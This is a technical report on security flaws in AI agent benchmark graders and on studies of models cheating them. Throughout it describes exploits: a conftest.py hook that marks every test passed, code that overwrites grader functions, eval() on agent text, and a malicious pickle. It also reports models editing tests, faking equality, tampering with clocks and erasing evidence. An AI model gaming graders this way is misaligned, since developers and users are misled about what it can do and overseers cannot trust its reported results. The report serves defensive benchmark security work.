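A size limit can make an honest agent fail for a reason unrelated to the question, because a query that returns a few hundred names can exceed 4,096 characters. Deep nesting can cause recursion errors in `ast.literal_eval()`, according to Code Pathfinder's *Dangerous eval() Usage Detected*, and a size limit doesn't fully prevent them, since 4,096 characters leave room for about two thousand nested pairs of brackets. The grader therefore also has to catch the parser's errors and turn them into a definite verdict.

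The simplest repair for AgentBench would be to enforce the type it already declares. Function call arguments normally arrive as JSON, so a proper answer is already a list of strings when it reaches the result processor and doesn't need to be parsed again. If the harness checks the type when the agent makes the call, it can return an error message and let the agent try again, which is fairer to honest agents than guessing what they meant after they have finished.

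Some answers are neither plain data nor full programs. In one Terminal-Bench task, a number puzzle, the tests passed the agent's arithmetic expression to eval(). A literal parser wouldn't work there because the grader has to calculate the expression's value, so Wang and colleagues replaced eval() with a small evaluator restricted to arithmetic. WebArena's grader needed to call functions named in its task files, so they restricted it to a fixed list of five. In both cases, the grader's author decides in advance which operations are possible, and the agent's text can't trigger any others.

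Other software has needed the same repair. According to Aikido Intel's *AIKIDO 2025 10369* (2025), the evaluation package promptflow-evals used eval() to parse tool calls until version 0.3.5 replaced it with ast.literal_eval(). SecureLayer7 (2026) describes a critical flaw in Xinference, a server for running models, in which eval() treated model output as Python source code. The programmers had given eval() empty sets of variables, but this did not make the call safe.

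Wang and colleagues count the literal parsers among the changes that worked. When they attacked the repaired versions of AgentBench and OSWorld again, the remaining passes came from other flaws, such as accepting forged output. If an agent can make the desktop command print the expected apps without changing the setting, OSWorld's repaired metric will parse the forged list correctly and award the pass.

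### Whether the repairs reached users

Wang and colleagues describe their patches for the ten benchmarks they audited as "merged or proposed", but do not say which applies to AgentBench or OSWorld. Anyone who runs either benchmark can check their copy by searching for eval() in result_processor.py (in AgentBench's database task) or basic_os.py (among OSWorld's metrics).

OSWorld's history suggests that general quality control is poor at finding this kind of flaw. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 working hours on four rounds of checks before the first release in April 2024. In 2025, a team of about ten people worked for roughly two months on about 300 problems reported by users, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The repairs XLANG Lab describes deal with websites that had changed, ambiguous instructions and graders that rejected valid solutions. These problems all make an honest agent's score wrong,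 whereas the eval() call scored honest agents correctly and was still there when Wang and colleagues audited the benchmark.

The flaw is in the first version of OSWorld. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives partial credit, and its tasks take agents more than 250 steps on average, up from fewer than 30. People who use a copy of the first version may have to wait for a fix after the maintainers have made it. Inspect Evals, for example, has pinned its version to one commit of OSWorld's code since March 2026, so its users get later changes only when someone updates that reference.

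## NetArena, where word filters guarded model-written code and commands

The graders in AgentBench and OSWorld didn't need eval() because they only had to read a list. NetArena's answers are programs and commands, so the harness has to run them. The developers relied on filters that looked for particular words, but these failed.

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on network engineering tasks, such as planning a datacenter's capacity or repairing a broken route. Recent benchmarks in the field had fewer than 300 questions because experts wrote each one by hand. NetArena uses templates to generate as many questions and reference answers as the user wants. It scores each attempt for correctness, speed and safety, which here means not breaking the network's rules or cutting working connections. The best of the five agents tested, all using GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-72B, scored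 below 60% on correctness.

### Three ways of running an answer

The capacity-planning application represents a datacenter as a graph of 5,493 nodes, such as switches and ports, with 6,424 links between them. A question might ask the model to add a switch and then count the switches in the same block. The model writes a Python function that takes the graph and returns the result. The harness runs this function and the reference function, then compares their results. Lists and text must be equal, and graphs must have the same structure. Wang and colleagues found that the harness ran both functions with exec() in the grader's own process, so the model's code shared memory with the code that recorded the verdict.

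The routing application uses Mininet, a program that simulates a network of routers, switches and computers. The harness introduces a fault, for instance by removing an address, and the model sends one command at a time until every machine can reach every other. The harness runs each command as root on the simulated machine that the model names. These machines offer less protection than they seem to, because Mininet simulates only the network, and by default they are ordinary processes with access to the real computer's files.

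The third application runs a small online shop on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. The shop has 11 services and 13 policies that control which services can communicate. The harness corrupts one or two policies and passes the model's repair commands to a shell. Wang and colleagues also found containers with elevated privileges and access to the host's cluster credentials, so a malicious answer could have led to control of the cluster or the host.

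The routing and Kubernetes tasks test the model by running its commands. A separate connectivity check decides the result, so a stray command more obviously endangers the host than the score. NetArena's safety score doesn't measure the danger to the host, so an agent could read the host's private files and still get full marks for safety if the simulated network kept working.

### Why the filters failed

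In the planning application, the filter deleted every line that began with "import", the usual way to load a module in Python, and the harness ran what was left. The other two applications checked commands against short lists of forbidden commands, which Wang and colleagues call trivial. The routing prompt also forbade certain commands, but a model can ignore that instruction.

A denylist is a list of forbidden items. Suppose a quiz program should refuse any calculation that equals 10, and its author puts "10" on a denylist. The program will accept `7+3` and refuse `100-1` because it checks the text of the calculation, not its result.

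A denylist blocks only the forms of an operation that its author thought of. Programming languages offer many ways to express the same operation, and in a shell, several installed programs can often produce the same effect. Lengthening the list blocks only the added entries, and an attacker needs just one alternative that the author missed or that a later software update introduced.

Even if the import filter had stopped every attempt to load a module, it would also have left the grader's own functions exposed, because they were already in the process where the model's code ran. The filter may have been written to tidy answers, since models often repeat imports that the harness has already made. Deleting a line and running the rest makes sense for that purpose, but it is a strange response to a suspected attack. It can also crash a legitimate answer that needs the deleted import.

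### 5,000 passes out of 5,030

Wang and colleagues submitted the same function for every planning question. When the grader ran it, the function replaced the grader's checking routine with one that always recorded a pass. All 5,000 planning questions passed, of the benchmark's 5,030 tasks. The other 30 presumably belong to routing and Kubernetes. If so, the two command denylists contributed nothing to the score, whatever risk they posed to the host.

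A model with access to GitHub could get the same score without running any code in the grader, because NetArena's public repository contains the 5,000 planning questions with their answers. The audit's rules did not allow exploits that downloaded or memorised answers, which is probably why this exploit used the harder method of running code.

The published file also weakens one of the benchmark's main advantages, its protection against contamination, where a model has already seen the test during training. Zhou and colleagues generate questions partly to prevent this, and they rate NetArena's risk as low. That rating is reasonable for someone who generates new questions for each evaluation, but not for anyone who uses the published set.

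Zhou and colleagues also propose NetArena as a training environment. In a first experiment with the routing application, they gave a small model 100 points for a correct repair and deducted 100 for an invalid command. Similar training on the planning questions could reinforce forged passes.

### Allowlists, and what the repair missed

With an allowlist, the harness runs only what its author has approved. If the author forgets a useful command, an honest agent can't run it, but the host stays safe. Wang and colleagues replaced both command denylists with allowlists and added several restrictions to the planning application.

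| Application | Original filter | Main changes in the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity planning | Deletes lines that begin with "import" | Broader import filter, fewer built-in functions, and a check that restores the grader's functions if they change |
| Routing | Short list of forbidden commands | Only named network tools, such as ip and route, with no special shell characters |
| Kubernetes | Short list of forbidden commands | Only the get and patch actions of kubectl, the Kubernetes command tool, with no special shell characters |

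The command allowlists are much safer, but they change the test, so scores from before and after the repair are not quite comparable. The repaired harness blocks kubectl's "describe" action, for example, which an engineer would often use to inspect a policy. The ban on special characters is also awkward for patch commands, which usually contain JSON, because JSON's braces and quotation marks have meanings in a shell. Passing the command as a list of arguments would avoid that conflict.

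The planning repair did worse, with 3,487 of the 5,030 tasks still passing when Wang and colleagues attacked it again. The model's program still ran in the grader's process and used the same graph library as the scoring code. The new check protected the grader's own functions but not that library. Restricting the names a program can use does not prevent it from changing the objects that the remaining names refer to, and the grader depended on one of those objects.

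To close the gap, Wang and colleagues recommend running the program in a separate process, a restricted form of Python or a sandbox. They also recommend generating the questions from private templates, because a script written from the public templates can translate each question directly into correct code. I am not sure that using such a script counts as cheating.

 Such a script does answer the questions, although it shows nothing about the model's understanding of networks.

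### Checking the program after parsing it

A filter can be more reliable if it examines a program's structure instead of its text. Before Python runs a program, it parses the text into a syntax tree. For `x = 1 + 3`, the tree contains an assignment to the name x and, below it, an addition of two constants. A checker can visit every node and reject any program that contains a node type not on an allowlist. Spacing and line breaks no longer matter. The arithmetic evaluator that Wang and colleagues wrote for Terminal-Bench applies the same principle to a very small language.

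Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, extend it to whole programs and suggest code benchmarks as one use. Their system, developed at the bank Capital One, first checks a program's syntax tree against a subset of Python that the user chose. It then translates the program into a version with added controls and runs it node by node. When the program calls a function, for example, STELP looks for that function on a list of permitted ones. STELP therefore detects some violations only when execution reaches them, after earlier lines have run.

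Shinde and colleagues tested STELP by having a language model insert weaknesses, such as endless loops or calls to eval(), into the 164 HumanEval solutions. Human reviewers removed the faulty samples, which left 470 unsafe programs. STELP blocked all 470 and ran 98.1% of the safe programs, refusing about three. CodeShield, a Meta tool that searches code for known insecure patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

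These results give little evidence of how STELP would perform against a determined attacker, because the language model inserted standard weaknesses and was not trying to get past STELP. None of the 12 types of weakness involved falsifying a score. Shinde and colleagues also measured the 98.1% on the same safe programs they had chosen the permissions to suit. Their comparison with CodeShield is uneven, since their table shows that CodeShield supports only two of the 12 types.

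Of the 470 blocked programs, STELP stopped 311 because they called a function that was not on its allowlist, which had only about 25 built-in functions. Nobody had to describe those attacks in advance, which is the main advantage of an allowlist. Another 30 ended in errors, such as division by zero, that ordinary Python would probably have raised as well.

STELP usually adds little time. Over 262 programs, the median increase was 0.19 milliseconds and the largest was 520 milliseconds. In a separate test, all 361 programs gave the correct output, but Shinde and colleagues had selected them for compatibility with the permitted subset.

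That subset excludes much normal Python. The published configuration doesn't allow class definitions or loops that begin with `while True`, even if a later line ends the loop. It also stops programs after 200 milliseconds. A NetArena answer that compared every pair of nodes would need about 15 million comparisons and could not finish in that time. Users can relax these settings, but then have to judge what each new permission makes possible.

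An honest agent can still complete the task after a refusal if the harness explains the refusal and allows another attempt. When Shinde and colleagues returned explanations to the model that wrote the code, it repaired 90.2% of the samples with fewer than two retries.

Shinde and colleagues recommend STELP as one of several layers of defence, and they rely on the overall time limit to catch deadlocks and some endless loops. They do not list attacks that STELP would miss.

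### An interpreter without host operations

STELP still depends on the ordinary Python interpreter, which can open files and start programs, so its checks must stop the model's code from using those functions. Pydantic, known for its Python data-validation library, instead wrote a new interpreter called Monty that lacks them. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, Monty by itself cannot open a file, connect to a network or start another program, so no filter is needed to block those actions. It can read the clock and get random numbers from the host, but users can restrict both.

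A program that needs something from outside must request it. For example, the user might supply a function that looks up a price. When the program calls this function, Monty pauses, the host runs the function with its own permissions, and Monty continues with the result. File access works similarly and is limited to the folders the user has made available.

For NetArena's planning questions, the host could keep the graph library and the scoring code outside Monty and give the model's program a few functions for reading and changing a copy of the graph. The program would then return a value without sharing memory with the grader. This would have prevented both the original exploit and the one that still worked after the repair.

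Using Monty would also require rewriting the task, because NetArena's instructions to models specify a graph object from the Python package networkx, and Monty doesn't support third-party packages. Pydantic's *The Python Subset* describes Monty as deliberately incomplete, with enough Python for a model to express its intended actions. Pydantic says Monty also lacks user-defined exception types and that its classes cannot extend built-in types such as lists. Monty could suit short, self-contained problems like those in HumanEval, but it won't work for a benchmark that tests changes to a large existing project, which needs its packages and its normal test runner.

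The published measurements are about speed. Pydantic's *Monty* reports that getting a new sandbox and running `1 + 1` takes 0.80 milliseconds with Monty and 195 milliseconds with a local Docker container. At those rates, running HumanEval's 32,800 programs one after another, each in a new sandbox, would require 26 seconds of startup time with Monty and nearly two hours with Docker. Pydantic measured Monty with a pool of worker processes already running but started each Docker container from scratch, which favours Monty.

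There is less evidence about security. Pydantic pays for reports of escapes. Willison (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code examine the May 2026 release and reported in *pydantic-monty investigation* that unsupported features generally produced clean errors and did not reach the host. This is encouraging, but the examination was far from a full security audit.

Besides relying on the language itself, Pydantic now runs every session of Monty's Python version in a separate worker process, so the host survives if a program crashes the interpreter. The separate process is probably why the current start-up time is at least 80 times longer than the company's earlier figure of single-digit microseconds, which Willison (2026) quoted in February in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*.

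Pydantic is unusually clear about what remains exposed:

- **Functions from the user.** Monty cannot make them safe. If one of them reads any file path it receives, the model's program can read any file that the host process can.
- **Reused workers.** A bug in the interpreter could let a program take over its worker, which by default serves 1,000 sessions before Monty replaces it. The program could then observe later sessions, much as one answer affected later samples in AgentBench. Pydantic advises using each worker only once when the callers do not trust each other, and a grader that handles competing agents should do the same.
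- **Time limits.** Local versions have no default deadline for a request, so the user has to set one. Monty's own limits on execution time do not include the time it takes to compile the program.
- **Saved sessions.** Monty does not check where a saved session came from, and a forged one can crash the process or return wrong results.
- **Remote workers.** The program at the other end of a remote connection may be ordinary Python with no restrictions, in which case safety depends entirely on the container or virtual machine around it.

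For customers who want stronger protection, Pydantic sells a version that adds isolation by the operating system.

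## SWE-bench and METR's tasks, where tests and agent code share a process

SWE-bench runs a software project's ordinary tests on code that the agent has changed, so the agent's code runs in the same process as the tests, as in HumanEval. A reviewer could search NetArena's harness for its exec() call, but SWE-bench needs no such call to run the agent's code.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real issues that users reported on GitHub. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's source code as it was before the fix, and it answers with a patch. SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people checked, has 500 tasks. The harness grades each patch in four steps:

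1. It applies the patch to the project in a fresh container.
2. It restores the test files that belong to the real fix, in case the agent edited them.
3. It runs the tests.
4. It reads the log of the test run and looks up which tests passed.

Suppose a date library wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, and the developers' fix came with a test called test_century. If an agent's patch corrects the rule, the log lists test_century as passed and the harness marks the task as solved. An agent that edits test_century instead gains nothing, because the second step undoes the edit.

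### The file that the reset misses

The second step restores only the files on a list. A conftest.py file that the agent adds is not on the list, so pytest still loads it when the tests start. Projects use conftest.py files for shared test setup, such as opening a test database.

A conftest.py file can also define hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at fixed points during a run. A hook can run just after a test, when pytest turns the outcome into a report, and change that report. Hooks have legitimate uses, such as attaching a screenshot to the report of a failed test.

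Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line file that changes every test outcome to "passed". In the date example, the agent's patch would contain only this file. The library would still get 1900 wrong, and test_century would run and fail, as it should. The hook would then change the outcome, and the harness would correctly read a log that falsely lists the test as passed.

The harness has one safeguard. According to Houlamy and colleagues, its code contains a note that a patch can print passing lines, and the harness catches this only when the test command also exits with an error. That stops a patch that prints false lines while pytest records real failures, but it probably doesn't stop the hook, because pytest counts failures from the same reports that the hook has changed.

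Wang and colleagues say in one place that the exploit works on "almost all" tasks and in another that it has a 100% success rate. "Almost all" sounds more plausible for this file alone, since a pytest hook has no effect on projects with their own test runner, such as Django. They built the exploit by hand and do not report that any model submitted a similar one in an ordinary run.

Removing every added conftest.py would block this file, but it would also break legitimate patches that need one. It would still leave a larger opening, because the tests import the project's own code, which the agent was supposed to rewrite, and imported code can change other parts of the process it runs in. Wang and colleagues' repair of SWE-bench Verified failed when they attacked it again, and they attribute this to the design rather than to a particular bug.

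### Code execution or misplaced trust

In Wang and colleagues' scheme, this flaw belongs to class V3 (the grader executes the agent's code) if pytest counts as part of the grader, because pytest executes a file that the agent supplied. If the grader is only the program that reads the log, no agent code runs in it, and the flaw is trust in untrusted output (V7).

V7 is a better label for the mistake than V3. Any grader that tests a patch has to run the agent's code, even a safe one. If V3 covered all of these graders, it would apply to every coding benchmark and would no longer identify a flaw that designers could fix. The avoidable mistake in SWE-bench was treating a log from the container that ran the patch as proof. AgentBench is a clearer case of V3, because its grader had no reason to run a list as code.

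The damage is also smaller than in AgentBench. Each patch runs in its own container, so the hook affects only one task and cannot access the host unless the container is misconfigured.

The SWE-bench container runs whatever the patch contains, so an operator should treat the benchmark as code execution when deciding how strong the container should be.

### What METR saw in its own tests

In June 2025, METR reported that recent frontier models were reward hacking in its evaluations without being asked to. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Houlamy and colleagues describe two of the cases. In one, the scorer had already calculated the correct answer when it called the model's program. A Python function keeps its variables in memory while it waits for a call to finish, and the called program can inspect them. The model's program found the answer there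 and returned it. In the other, a model replaced the evaluator with a stub that accepted every submission.

A third case comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports that models such as o3 replaced the function that returns the time in order to deceive the scoring code. If a program can change the clock used to measure its speed, it can make the scorer report any speed.

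To read the scorer's variables or change its clock, the model's program must run inside the scorer's process. The separate user account in METR's Task Standard protects files, but it cannot prevent this, because once the scorer loads the model's program, both run under the scorer's account.

It is harder to say how often this happened. Wang and colleagues cite a rate of more than 30% of evaluation runs for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they do not say which tasks the figure covers, and the rate on a single task can be far from the average. A participant in one of BlueDot's AI safety courses described a small reproduction on BlueDot's blog, using o3 on RE-Bench's training-optimisation task, in which a language model acting as judge found reward hacking in all ten runs.

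The same participant tried two changes to the instructions. Stating that the model had to train and could not copy a reference model made no difference. Adding a sentence warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three of ten runs. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but with ten runs the true rate under the warning could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

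This result fits METR's explanation. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) attributes the cheating to misalignment and says the models know it is against users' intentions "and cheat anyway". If o3 had merely misunderstood the task, the clearer instructions should have helped more than the threat. But one task and one judge are weak evidence for a general claim about what models know.

METR has since examined newer models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, a press account of that work, describes an Anthropic agent that cheated although its instructions ruled out cheating and workarounds. It also describes an OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached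 its result. These single incidents show that the conduct continued in models newer than those of 2025, but not how common it is.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

People and models both make mistakes when judging whether a suspicious run was cheating. Zhong and colleagues avoided most of this problem by altering the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, which makes honest success impossible. In one problem, a function should count certain integers between 10 and 20. The correct count is 2, but the altered test expects 3.

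The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. Each comes in two versions, one in which a test expects a single wrong value and one in which two tests contradict each other. Agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit several times. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that follows them fails the tests, so the ideal score is 0%.

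GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the contradictory version, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong value. Part of that gap may be because the agents had a shell and an editor for SWE-bench but no tools for LiveCodeBench, and most models cheated more when they had tools.

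The models cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, counting calls so that the same input could give different results, or changing what "equal" means. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time.

Changing what "equal" means is the method closest to this report's subject. When a Python test compares two values, Python calls a comparison method that belongs to one of them. If the agent's code returns an object of a type the agent defined, the test can end up running the agent's comparison method. In one Django task, a value had to equal two different strings at once, and GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects equal any string. This let the agent's code decide the outcome of an unmodified test without eval() or a configuration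 file. A grader can prevent this by accepting only plain values, such as ordinary strings and numbers, before comparing them.

Zhong and colleagues also tested ways to reduce cheating. The table gives cheating rates on the contradictory versions.

| Change | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% | over 85% to 33% | – |
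| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, SWE-bench | 66% to 54% | – | 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human, SWE-bench | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% | much smaller effect |

Instructions worked very well on short problems but poorly on large projects, so a benchmark like SWE-bench should not rely on them. The option to stop worked better with OpenAI's models, perhaps because it gave them a way to finish. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered honest scores on the original benchmark. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but did not stop the other three methods of cheating.

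These rates do not estimate how much of an ordinary SWE-bench score comes from cheating, because most ordinary tasks have an honest solution and a model that finds it has no need to cheat. A few passes may also not be deliberate cheating. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following a wrong test as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model invented an excuse or misread the task.

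Other researchers have begun to use the problems for larger experiments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Some agents had planted teammates, and every agent got an explicit rule against changing tests, special-casing inputs or altering the harness.

### Ordinary runs at a government institute

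In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on a search for cheating in logs it had collected for other purposes. A language model searched the logs, and people reviewed each successful case. The search may have missed some cases.

CAISI found that successful cheating was rare on SWE-bench Verified when it ran 498 tasks once with each of five models. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would clearly not fix the problem. In one, the bug made an assertion fail, and the model commented out the assertion. Those five cases would change o4-mini's score by only about one percentage point. OpenAI's o3 passed two tasks after it looked up a newer version of the project's code. Opus 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 had no successful cases of either kind.

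Failed attempts were more common. All five models edited test files on at least one task, and o4-mini did so most often, with eight instances. These edits had no effect because the second step of SWE-bench's grading resets the test files.

One failed attempt resembled the auditors' exploit. The model o3 tried to make the tests import a newer, already repaired version of the project. CAISI's example is a file named sitecustomize.py, which Python can load when it starts and which, like conftest.py, takes effect without any test importing it. Unlike the auditors' exploit, the attempt did not try to rewrite the test results. It shows that models try to use automatically loaded files in ordinary runs.

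On two security benchmarks, the successful cases didn't involve the grader's code. In Cybench, where the agent has to find a secret string, GPT-5 found answers online three times and o3 did once. In CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a particular software vulnerability, but the grader checks only for an effect on the target server. GPT-4o passed one such check by sending the server endless random data until it stopped responding, which the grader wrongly counted as exploiting the vulnerability.

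The most damaging SWE-bench case that Wang and colleagues recount was also a leak of answers. The developers of the model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4%, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's version history.

### Newer models

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models still search for such leaks when there are none. Gui ran eight models, from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax, three times on each of 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. The sandbox blocked network access, and the version history contained nothing later than the starting point. Nearly all of the models searched for the answer anyway, first in later commits, then in deleted data in the version-control storage, then in newer copies of the source elsewhere on the disk.

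On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash showed such behaviour on nine and Kimi-K2.7-Code on one. Gui considers the Kimi case ordinary engineering because the task was to repair a build system. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, showed the behaviour only on that same task out of all 20. Gui did not test GPT models because their interface was incompatible with the harness.

Some of Gui's categories are broad. For example, listing a system's installed libraries counts toward the most severe one, although a programmer might do that for innocent reasons. The agents could only read files, so the experiment measured searches for answers and could not have detected tampering with a grader. Gui plausibly attributes the searching to training environments that leaked answers, but the experiment did not examine the agents' training.

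Gui found that harder tasks tended to draw cheating attempts from more models, while Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. These findings are compatible. A model on one of Gui's tasks starts looking for a way to cheat when its honest work stalls, which happens more on hard tasks. On an impossible task, honest work always fails, and a simpler project makes it easier to write a cheat that passes.

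*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark where agents repair faults in running web applications, reports a case in which a model actually ran code in a grader. In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 attacked the grader instead of completing the task. It sent the grader's container an object in pickle, a Python format for storing data. Loading a pickle can execute code, and the grader loaded this one automatically. Fu and colleagues blame their own environment, which omitted the criteria for submitting an answer.

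This is remote code execution in the full sense because the code crossed a network, and it clearly belongs in class V3. A plain data format such as JSON would have closed that route. The case shows that a 2026 model can do this without an auditor's exploit, but not how often it would, because Fu and colleagues don't say how many runs they made with that version.

For the final version, Fu and colleagues had four language models judge the same 2,272 attempts. The share flagged as at least suspicious ranged from 15.0% with Claude Opus 5 as the judge to 68.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The share flagged in the more serious category, a strategy to pass the checks without the intended repair, ranged from 0.0% to 3.2%. The judges agreed fairly well about which attempts were more suspicious, so much of the disagreement seems to be about how suspicious an attempt must be before it is flagged. A single cheating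 rate from a model judge therefore means little unless other judges confirm it. Fu and colleagues also cite SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, whose developers found that agents had bypassed the verifier in 10.2% of attempts.

### When training rewards the cheating

Developers also use this kind of test to train models, where a false pass can affect the model's behaviour as well as its score. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the researchers trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable tests and gave them hints about the exploits. The models learned to cheat and then also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tests. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated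 with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy the researchers tested was to say in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The models still cheated, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on problems from ImpossibleBench. One exploit they made available was ending the program with a success status before any test ran, which works only because the program and the tests share a process. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt. They also scored higher on tests of blackmail and framing a colleague than models trained with the exploits closed. With the permissive prompt, scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha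 and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from the prompt, so closing the exploits is the safer remedy where possible.

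## How common the flaw is and whether patches remove it

Wang and colleagues published the exploits against AgentBench, OSWorld, NetArena and SWE-bench in a single study in May 2026. They audited ten popular agent benchmarks with BenchJack, their automated tool, and then tried to repair them. They chose benchmarks that leading AI companies use regularly or that were among the newest for coding, so the ten are not a random sample. The results can't be used to estimate how common the flaw is among the hundreds of other benchmarks released in recent years.

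### How the audit worked

BenchJack guides a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code in this study, through three main stages. The agent first maps the grader by finding the script that starts an evaluation, the functions that compute the score, and the points where agent-controlled data reaches them. It then checks the grader for the eight classes of flaw and records each finding with the line of code, the affected tasks, and a severity from low to critical. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it against the benchmark, and revises it based on the tasks that still fail, repeating this until the score stops rising.

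The exploit must start the benchmark through its official entry point and leave the benchmark's files alone until the evaluation begins. It must use the benchmark's default agent or, if there is none, a minimal one. A script may replace the model, but it may use only information a model could see and actions it could take. Memorised answers, downloaded files and mistakes by the person running the benchmark don't count.

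At least two of the exploits fit these rules poorly. For MLE-bench, the exploit downloads the original public data from Kaggle, the competition site the tasks come from, and reconstructs the hidden answers. For WebArena, the script that stands in for the model also answers the calls meant for the judge model, which an ordinary agent doesn't control. Both benchmarks have real flaws, but their hack rates (the share of tasks an exploit passes without solving them) are less comparable with the others than they look.

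### What a search for eval() finds

BenchJack also gives the agent static-analysis tools, which examine code without running it. The simplest method, searching the grader's source for "eval(", would have found the calls in AgentBench and OSWorld within seconds.

A text search for `eval(` would also have found many harmless lines. In PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, `model.eval()` only switches a neural network from training to use. The search also flags `ast.literal_eval()`, a safe parser used to fix the flaw. Tools that parse the program first, such as Semgrep and Bandit, can distinguish these calls, and BenchJack includes both tools.

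Working out whose text reaches the call is harder. An eval() that reads the grader's own settings may be harmless, but the one in OSWorld was dangerous because its text came from a virtual machine that the agent controlled. Someone has to trace the text back to its source, which in OSWorld meant following it across a network connection. BenchJack has a tool that maps some of these paths, and the coding agent has to trace the rest.

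A search also misses code that runs without any such call, like a conftest.py file that doesn't exist until the agent writes it. BenchJack's instructions therefore describe the tools' output as leads and state that the tools are certain to miss some flaws.

### 219 findings and ten exploits

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and built a working exploit for every benchmark. The exploits confirm only the flaws they use, so many of the 219 are supported only by the coding agent's reading of the code. The table gives the main flaw each exploit used, the tasks that exploit passed, and the tasks a new exploit passed after one round of patches.

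| Benchmark | Main flaw | Passed at first | Passed after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Trust in untrusted output | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Shared environment, trust in untrusted output | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
| FrontierSWE | Shared environment, trust in untrusted output | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Shared environment | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
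| SkillsBench | Shared environment | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
| MLE-bench | Answers within reach, gaps in scoring logic | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| WebArena | Answers within reach, loose text matching | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
| OSWorld | Trust in untrusted output | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
| NetArena | Code execution | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| AgentBench | Code execution | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |

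(For Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues list 89 tasks in their overview but count 241 in the detailed results.)

Nine of the ten initial scores are close to perfect. Code execution is the main flaw in only two of the ten benchmarks, but five ran eval() or exec() on text that an agent could influence: AgentBench, NetArena, OSWorld, WebArena and, in two tasks, Terminal-Bench. SkillsBench is a sixth if one counts a task whose grader loaded the agent's answer from a pickle file. Of these six, only NetArena needed to run a whole program written by the model.

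Wang and colleagues found that code execution was the most severe class of flaw and one of the more numerous, but that a shared environment was easier to exploit across a whole benchmark. In Terminal-Bench, for example, the two eval() calls were in the tests for two tasks, so an attacker would have needed a separate answer for each and gained only two passes. The shared container let one exploit pass all 241 tasks.

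This pattern has exceptions. In AgentBench, one answer was enough to corrupt the long-running worker. How much an eval() call can affect depends on how long its process runs and what else that process can change. The coding agent assigned the severity ratings, which reflect how much damage a flaw could do more than how many tasks it exposed.

### What the patches stopped

A second coding agent read each exploit and the list of flaws, then patched the benchmark. When Wang and colleagues reran the old exploits, the hack rate fell to nearly zero on almost every benchmark. They then had BenchJack attack the patched versions afresh, and the new hack rate was below half the original on only four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). If a reported exploit fails after a patch, that is therefore only weak evidence that the benchmark is secure.

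After the AgentBench repair, none of the 300 database samples passed, and all 135 new passes came from operating-system tasks, which had scored zero under the first exploit. Those tasks had been vulnerable all along, so even BenchJack's first hack rate was too low.

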